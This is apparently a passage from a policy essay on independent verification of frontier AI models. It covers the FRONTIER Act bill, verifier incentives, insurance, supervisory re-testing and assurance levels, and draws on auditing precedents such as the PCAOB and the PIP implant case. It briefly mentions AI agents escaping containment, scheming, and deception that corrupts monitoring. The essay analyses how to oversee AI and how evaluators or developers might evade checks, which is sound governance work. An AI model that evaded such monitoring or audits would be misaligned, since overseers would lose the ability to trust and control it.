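The most detailed version is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Trahan was still reworking it in November.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit whether it complied with its own safety framework. A "very large" developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. A developer counts as very large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion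 on AI development. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet both conditions.

The IVO would send an assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have fourteen days to explain how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The assessment would have to cover risks from the developer's internal use of models as well as from release, so it would cover tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or deployment.

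A public official would therefore still make the final decision in an emergency. In less urgent cases, the bill requires the developer to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but later regulations would determine when the developer must correct the fault.

Under the standard the bill sets for verifiers, a developer's safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This leaves most of the judgement to the IVO. Suppose two IVOs expect a model to bring benefits worth $20 billion and agree that the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of disaster at 1%, an expected cost of $10 billion, and passes the model. The other puts it at 3%, an expected cost of $30 billion, and fails it. No existing test could show which is right. Even if they agreed on 1%, the public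 might reasonably refuse to accept that risk for that benefit, and a private firm has no special authority to decide for the public.

The licensing rules are also more demanding than California's. The Commerce Department would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. It would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to write down their concerns, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable concern, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

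However, the bill would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. Under this rule, though, a careless IVO could lose its licence but would not owe victims damages.

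The duty to retain an IVO would begin one year after the department first licenses one that can take on a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act bill |
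|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an evaluator? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is large enough | Yes, with a licensed IVO for the very largest |
| What does the evaluator need? | Designation, if it wants to call itself an IVO | Registration from 2029 | Independence and adherence to accepted auditing standards | A federal licence to act as an IVO |
| What does it assess? | Risks of a system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Illinois law | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate |
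| What can happen to a lax evaluator? | Loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Its signed report exposes its work to officials | Loss of licence, but few lawsuits |

The federal FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new substantive duties on developers for auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. Illinois's audit requirement seems more likely to be overridden than California's rules for auditors, because California's SB 813 does not require developers to undergo an audit.

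### Will companies choose lenient verifiers?

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that judge them. An IVO with high standards could lose clients to one with lower standards, even if both are honest. Competition among IVOs is supposed to improve methods, but it also gives developers more verifiers to choose from. Each extra verifier is another chance of a mistaken pass, as when a developer builds several set-ups for one test. If each verifier has an independent 16% chance of wrongly passing a model, and the developer can guess which ones would, the developer's chance of finding one that would is 29% with two verifiers and 83% with ten.

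Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813 and promotes the IVO model, answers that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. It also likes the FRONTIER Act because the bill sets one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law. Revocation is a strong answer when failures are frequent and visible, but as the twenty-year example shows, it is much weaker for rare catastrophes, which also expose the verifier only after the harm is done.

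Supporters of the bill also point to older industries. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft can fly. That is true, but the 737 MAX showed how much a regulator can miss when it relies on people the manufacturer pays.

Credit ratings offer a better defence of letting companies pay their verifiers. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and many people blame this for the generous ratings before the 2008 crisis. The Progressive Policy Institute disagrees. It found that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, and it considers the ratings a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives would produce. But ratings can rank securities correctly while making all of them look too safe. A correct ranking helps an investor choose between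 two bonds, whereas a verifier has to decide whether a model's risk is below a limit, so it also needs to get the level of risk right.

Some rules would reduce the problem without abolishing the market. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time makes it harder to hide an unfavorable one. The state could also require a developer to keep the same IVO for several years and to give officials a reason for any switch. The surest remedy is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers, but verifiers would then stop competing for developers' business, and the state would have to find another way to reward good methods.

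### Requiring insurance instead

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money when the harm occurs, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully, charge more to cover a dangerous model and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones. The insurer could still hire specialists to test the model, but they would work for a client that wants an accurate answer.

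Insurers might also pay for safety work that no developer would fund alone. The Institute for Law & AI compares them to an insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood and so gains more from shared protection than any one household does. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covers several developers could pay for research into containing AI agents, since an escape at any of those developers would cost it money.

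Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably will not work unless someone is legally liable for the harm. An insurer has no reason to prevent harm that no court would make its client pay for. The 2025 version of SB 813 would therefore have worked against an insurance scheme, because it made it harder for victims to win cases against certified developers.

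Liability is also a weaker deterrent when a disaster could cost more than the developer can pay. Victims bear the rest of the loss, which Lawfare describes as the "judgment-proof" problem. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by at most $50 million, so the developer has little financial reason to buy it.

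Compulsory insurance would not fix this unless the policy covered most of the damage. If the law required $20 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout for this disaster would be $20 million a year, so it could offer a discount of only about $10 million for the safeguard. Insurance would work better for smaller harms, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, because a policy could cover the whole loss.

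### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but there are almost none for AI catastrophes. If developers had operated for a combined 60 years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as about 5%, with 95% confidence. Before costs and profit, an insurer that assumed 5% would charge nearly $500 million a year for $10 billion of cover, while one that trusted experts who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would charge $1 million. Developers would tend to buy from the cheaper insurer, just as they would tend to choose the more lenient IVO.

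The cheaper insurer at least risks its own capital. But its managers could collect premiums and bonuses for many years without a disaster before anyone found out the price was too low, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer as well as its client. The state would have to check the insurers' reserves and assumptions, much as it would have to check the IVOs' tests.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data. It also proposes that Congress prepare a public backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that combines private insurance for nuclear plants with shared industry funds and a limit on liability. CSIS also wants governments to license IVOs, so it treats verification and insurance as complements. That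 seems right, because an insurer with few past losses to study needs someone to examine the model. Letting the insurer choose the IVO would also be sensible, since the insurer loses money if the IVO is too lenient.

An insurer can also reward better safeguards without knowing the exact risk. If it can reliably tell that one developer contains its agents better than another, it can offer the first a lower price. But it needs more than this ranking to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

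AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as another way to price the risk. Investors would put up money in advance, and the developer would pay them regularly for bearing the risk. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose the money. A regulator could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. A separate fund would hold the money from the start, so it would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. The price would also show how large investors think the risk is, although they have no more past catastrophes to learn from than insurers do.

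For risks that private insurers cannot cover, Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer. Developers whose training runs exceed a threshold would have to pay the government a risk-based fee for each run. In the example of the $2 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the whole expected harm would start at $2 billion a year, and the safeguard would save the developer $1 billion. That saving depends on the fee falling when the developer becomes safer, but Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, a measure of training scale that accounts for more efficient methods. A fee based on effective compute alone would encourage smaller training runs without rewarding better safeguards.

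Some harms are too large for any of these schemes to cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor interviewed in AXRP's *28* (2024), calls them "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, disasters that stop the courts from functioning, and disasters that kill so many people that no plausible insurance policy could pay the damages. Trout accepts that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. A lawsuit over a smaller accident might still make a developer more careful, but a regulator that wants to prevent the largest harms needs the power to stop a model before it causes them.

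## Checking the evaluators

A government that licenses verifiers, accredits laboratories or hires contractors relies on tests it did not run. If the harm it fears is a rare catastrophe, it cannot wait to learn from outcomes which evaluators were careless, so it has to check their work.

A public body can check evaluators by repeating some of their tests itself. A repeat can show that a reported score was wrong, but not why. It must use the same version of the model that the evaluator tested, with the same safeguards switched off. Developers change their models often, so the public body should require them to store a copy at the time of the first test.

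An inspector can look for the reason in the evaluator's working papers, which include its prompts, logs, drafts and messages. Reading them costs much less than running the test again, and may show that the evaluator ran the test five times and reported the second result, or deleted a paragraph after a call from the developer. But the evaluator chooses what goes into its papers, so where the model ran on the developer's servers, the inspector should also get the developer's copy of the logs and compare the two sets.

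An unannounced visit shows whether an evaluator's paperwork describes its ordinary practice. An inspector might watch whatever run is under way and ask a grader to explain the previous day's marks. With a week's notice, the evaluator could put its best staff on the job. Much AI testing happens on remote servers, so a supervisor could get a similar benefit from being able to open the evaluator's logs at any time.

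The public body can also send one model to several evaluators without telling them about each other. Three government institutes found the faults in their mathematics scores this way, because their results differed. Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence if they use the same tool. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an auditor and the system it audits can fail together if both use the same underlying model. It proposes grading every audit on the auditor's independence, the model behind the auditor's tools, and the evidence. It also cites a review by Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest accounting firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

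### How many tests to repeat

Suppose an evaluator has filed k false results, and the supervisor repeats a randomly chosen share r of all tests. Each false result escapes with probability 1 − r, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − r)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − r)^k

With five false results, repeating 10% of the tests gives a 41% chance of catching at least one, and repeating 30% gives 83%. To reach 95%, the supervisor would have to repeat about 45%. (The formula treats each choice as independent. If the supervisor repeats exactly 10 tests out of 100, the true figure is 41.6%.)

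These figures are much less reassuring if false results are rare. If the supervisor repeats the tests on a random 10% of models, an evaluator that is honest about 99 models and lies about the most dangerous one has a 90% chance of not being caught. The supervisor should therefore always repeat the tests on which the release of the most capable models depends, and repeat a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, evaluators would learn which tests nobody checks.

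As before, deterrence requires that the chance of detection times the penalty exceed the gain from cheating. But an evaluator that cheats repeatedly collects the gain each time and may pay the penalty only once. If each false result is worth G and the penalty is P, cheating k times does not pay as long as

[1 − (1 − r)^k] × P > k × G

Suppose an evaluator gains $50,000 from each false result and faces a single $400,000 penalty if the supervisor finds any. The supervisor repeats 30% of tests at the end of each year. One false result brings an expected penalty of $120,000, so it is unprofitable. Ten bring a 97% chance of detection and an expected penalty of about $389,000, but the evaluator gains $500,000, so it still profits. The supervisor can prevent this by rechecking all of the evaluator's reports after finding one false result, and imposing a penalty for each further one.

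Evaluators also have to believe that the supervisor will impose the penalty. If only two groups can examine a training run for signs of scheming, a supervisor will hesitate to ban one of them. Accounting had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed and the "Big Five" firms became the Big Four. If evaluators expect a supervisor to impose a $400,000 penalty only half the time, it deters them about as much as a $200,000 penalty they are sure to face. Smaller sanctions, such as a fine, a public correction or a temporary ban on one kind of test, may deter more because the supervisor would be more willing to impose them.

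### When a different result does not prove a fault

This arithmetic assumes that a repeat exposes every false result. In the two invented tests described earlier, honest laboratories' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the refusal test and 12.6 on the agent test. Two honest scores differ from each other by more than that, because both vary, so the standard deviation of the gap is √2 times as large. A supervisor that wants to accuse no more than 5% of honest evaluators can challenge only gaps larger than

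1.96 × √2 × s_R

which is about 4 points on the refusal test and 35 on the agent test.

If an evaluator adds 10 points to its score to help a failing model pass, a repeat of the refusal test would lead to a challenge more than 99% of the time. A repeat of the agent test would do so only about 9% of the time, hardly more than the 5% for an honest evaluator. If the supervisor repeats 30% of tests, deterring cheating would require a penalty for a challenge of a little over three times the gain on the refusal test, but nearly 40 times the gain on the agent test.

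A penalty that large would also hit honest evaluators. Under the same rules, an honest evaluator has a 1.5% chance of being challenged on each agent test it reports, compared with 2.6% for a cheat. Evaluators might leave the field or report whatever they expect the supervisor to find. The second would be worse, because the supervisor would lose the independent opinion it wanted.

For work that depends on judgement, the supervisor should therefore examine the evaluator's conduct more than its conclusion. It can ask whether the evaluator ran the tasks it listed, when it decided how to count cheating, which attempts it discarded, and what access the developer refused. Most of these questions have definite answers. For example, METR would have been at fault if it had disclosed only the lowest of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of which figure was best.

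A supervisor can also compare an evaluator's findings on developers that hire it with its findings on developers that do not. If its findings on clients are more favorable, a quirk of its method is a less likely explanation, because the quirk should affect both groups. But this comparison needs many reports on similar models, and few AI evaluators produce that many.

### Four levels of assurance

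The more evidence an auditor takes on trust, the more checking its conclusion needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much was taken on trust. The paper appeared in January 2026, the same month a former OpenAI policy chief launched AVERI, a non-profit institute to promote independent audits (Fortune, 2026).

The proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, because they can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A company might guard its public chatbot well but give an internal research model far more permissions. It might secure its paid interface but leave the model's weights poorly protected, or loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave.

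| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it should detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
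| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal safety arguments, decision records, sample logs and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of results | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
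| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The cost figures are loose estimates. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the developer. In January 2026, the paper estimated that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. It estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began quickly.

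Existing reviews were at the bottom of this scale. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits, though it says that some other professions would not call such limited work an audit. METR's arrangement with Anthropic in October 2026 looks closer to AAL-2, since METR's team can speak to staff and use internal systems. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic does not show the team the models' architecture.

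The lower and upper levels differ mostly in how they treat deception. In an interview with Lawfare, Miles Brundage, AVERI's founding director, discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran cleaner only during them. An AAL-2 auditor reproduces some of the developer's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. At the higher levels, auditors would look for what the company has left out. They could check whether the declared training runs account for all the computing power the company has used, and pay bounties to employees who reveal hidden runs.

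### The proposed auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body to supervise auditors, modelled on the US body that inspects financial auditors. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and accredit auditors. It would also inspect their work, partly by having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit. It could withdraw accreditation and, after serious violations, fine auditors or refer them for prosecution. To prevent capture, much of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency, which matters because inspectors could earn far more at the AI companies being audited.

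The paper acknowledges serious obstacles. If the standards are too rigid, auditors will follow checklists without using their judgment, and if they are too loose, developers will look for auditors who will give them favourable opinions. There are few specialists. An auditor can rarely prove that a company has shown it everything, since an employee could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. The records that would reassure outsiders are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Privacy technology might let auditors test a model without seeing its secrets, but it had worked only on small models when the paper was written. Until laws require audits, the paper relies on customers, insurers, investors and government purchasers to demand them.

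*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the broadest audit scope in the literature, but points out that neither this proposal nor any other would audit whether a developer's staff understand their own systems. If AI agents write much of the code and the documents, every file could be in order even though no employee can explain why the model behaves as it does. An auditor could test staff understanding by asking engineers to predict the effect of a change in training and then comparing their predictions with the actual result.

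A second difficulty is that an inspector needs a standard to judge auditors against. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of how AI systems fit together and found more than 28 approaches to 33 qualities. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and over half the documents did not specify the auditor's role. The review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. A supervisory body set up now would therefore spend its first years writing standards. In the meantime it could enforce rules of conduct, such as keeping logs and disclosing limits on access.

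### The American audit inspectorate

Financial auditing shows what such a body can do where detailed standards exist. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been selling it consulting. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the fees at about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the consulting. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Until then, American auditors had largely policed themselves. According to Thomson Reuters, the PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies and inspects smaller firms every three years.

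The PCAOB's inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often because they look risky, and review parts of the work. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", broadly means the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. PCAOB (2026), a report on Deloitte, explains that this does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors found such deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits. The PCAOB thus already supervises judgement by examining the evidence behind an opinion, and a careful auditor can pass inspection even if the opinion was wrong.

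Inspectors found these deficiencies in 12% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2020, 16% in 2021, and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. The rate then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Ho and Flook (2026). In 2025, the rate was 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG.

Other auditors did much worse. Across all the firms inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that inspectors selected in 2025. Inspectors do not select audits at random, so these figures do not estimate the quality of all audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. This point is fair, although the Center represents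 auditors and has an interest in making it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall to 8% at 1 in 14,000. That leaves better auditing, a change in inspection methods or a change in the regulator's attitude. If 20% of audits were still deficient but inspectors had begun to miss three in five of the deficient ones, the published rate would also be 8%.

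The second explanation is plausible. The board's chair was forced out in July 2025, and financial penalties fell by half that year, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The inspectorate's budget has also fallen (Ellis 2026). None of this proves that the inspections became weaker, and the improvement had begun in 2024, before the change of leadership. The PCAOB could find out by having one team re-inspect a mixture of audits from 2023 and 2025, using the same method for all of them and without seeing the earlier verdicts. An AI inspectorate should plan this kind of check from the start, because its published rates will be just as ambiguous.

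Some findings also stay secret. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the inspectorate from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG. The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but a client choosing an auditor in the meantime does not learn about them. AI developers could release several generations of models in a year, so a much shorter period would be safer for AI evaluations.

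### The PIP breast implants

The medical device maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) offers a harder test, because it lied about its product. The French company filled breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. The fraud came to light in 2010, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017). FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by then.

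PIP could sell the implants in Europe because TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified them. For devices in the highest risk class, a notified body had to examine the product's design, audit the manufacturer's quality system, and then keep monitoring whether the manufacturer followed that system. The design on paper used approved silicone, so examining it could not reveal the fraud. Testing finished implants or comparing PIP's purchases with its sales might have revealed it.

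TÜV's side had said that it checked PIP's raw-material records. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that further investigation might have shown that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In a hypothetical case, a company that sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only 5 tonnes, an auditor can question the shortfall without understanding silicone chemistry. Comparing an AI developer's computing bills with its declared training runs is the same kind of check.

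The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was at fault. A German court rejected a patient's claim in 2013, and an appeal court upheld that decision, according to CMS. Also in 2013, a commercial court in Toulon, France, ruled against TÜV and ordered it to make initial compensation payments. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in July 2015 and held that TÜV and its French subsidiary had "fulfilled their obligations", according to Obelis' *French Court of Appeal clears Notified Body Liability*.

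The German case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* in February 2017. The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The Court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages directly (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

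The weakness in the first part of the ruling is that an auditor that never tests a device or reads an invoice is unlikely to come across the evidence that would trigger its duty to investigate further. A law for AI evaluators should therefore require every audit to include some checks for deception, even when no one suspects it.

In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned the Aix decision. It reasoned that because TÜV's side said it had checked the raw-material records, TÜV's side should have investigated further and was negligent not to. The court sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal to reconsider the facts. In May 2021 that court dismissed many of the claims, including those of all women who received implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The company stresses the failed claims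 in its statement, but the cut-off date suggests that the court treated at least some later implants differently. Two managers and two employees of PIP were separately convicted of defrauding the notified body.

The French reasoning is useful for AI because the judges could compare what the auditors said they had checked with what they had done, without deciding how dangerous the implants were. A court could likewise hold an AI evaluator liable for claiming to have read training logs that it never opened, but not for honestly misjudging what the logs meant after examining them properly.

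The FRONTIER Act bill's legal protection for licensed verifiers would probably block a negligence claim like the one in the PIP case. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends some legal protection for auditors, but only if they follow best practice, so a careless auditor could still be held liable.

Even fair liability can discourage evaluators from taking on work. Jones Day warned that the French ruling could put more strain on notified bodies at a time when manufacturers already struggled to find one. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, so losing some would matter more. A legislature could cap evaluators' liability for negligence, require them to carry insurance up to the cap, and leave liability for deliberate falsehood unlimited. The developer would still be liable for the rest of the harm, since it built the model and chose to release it.
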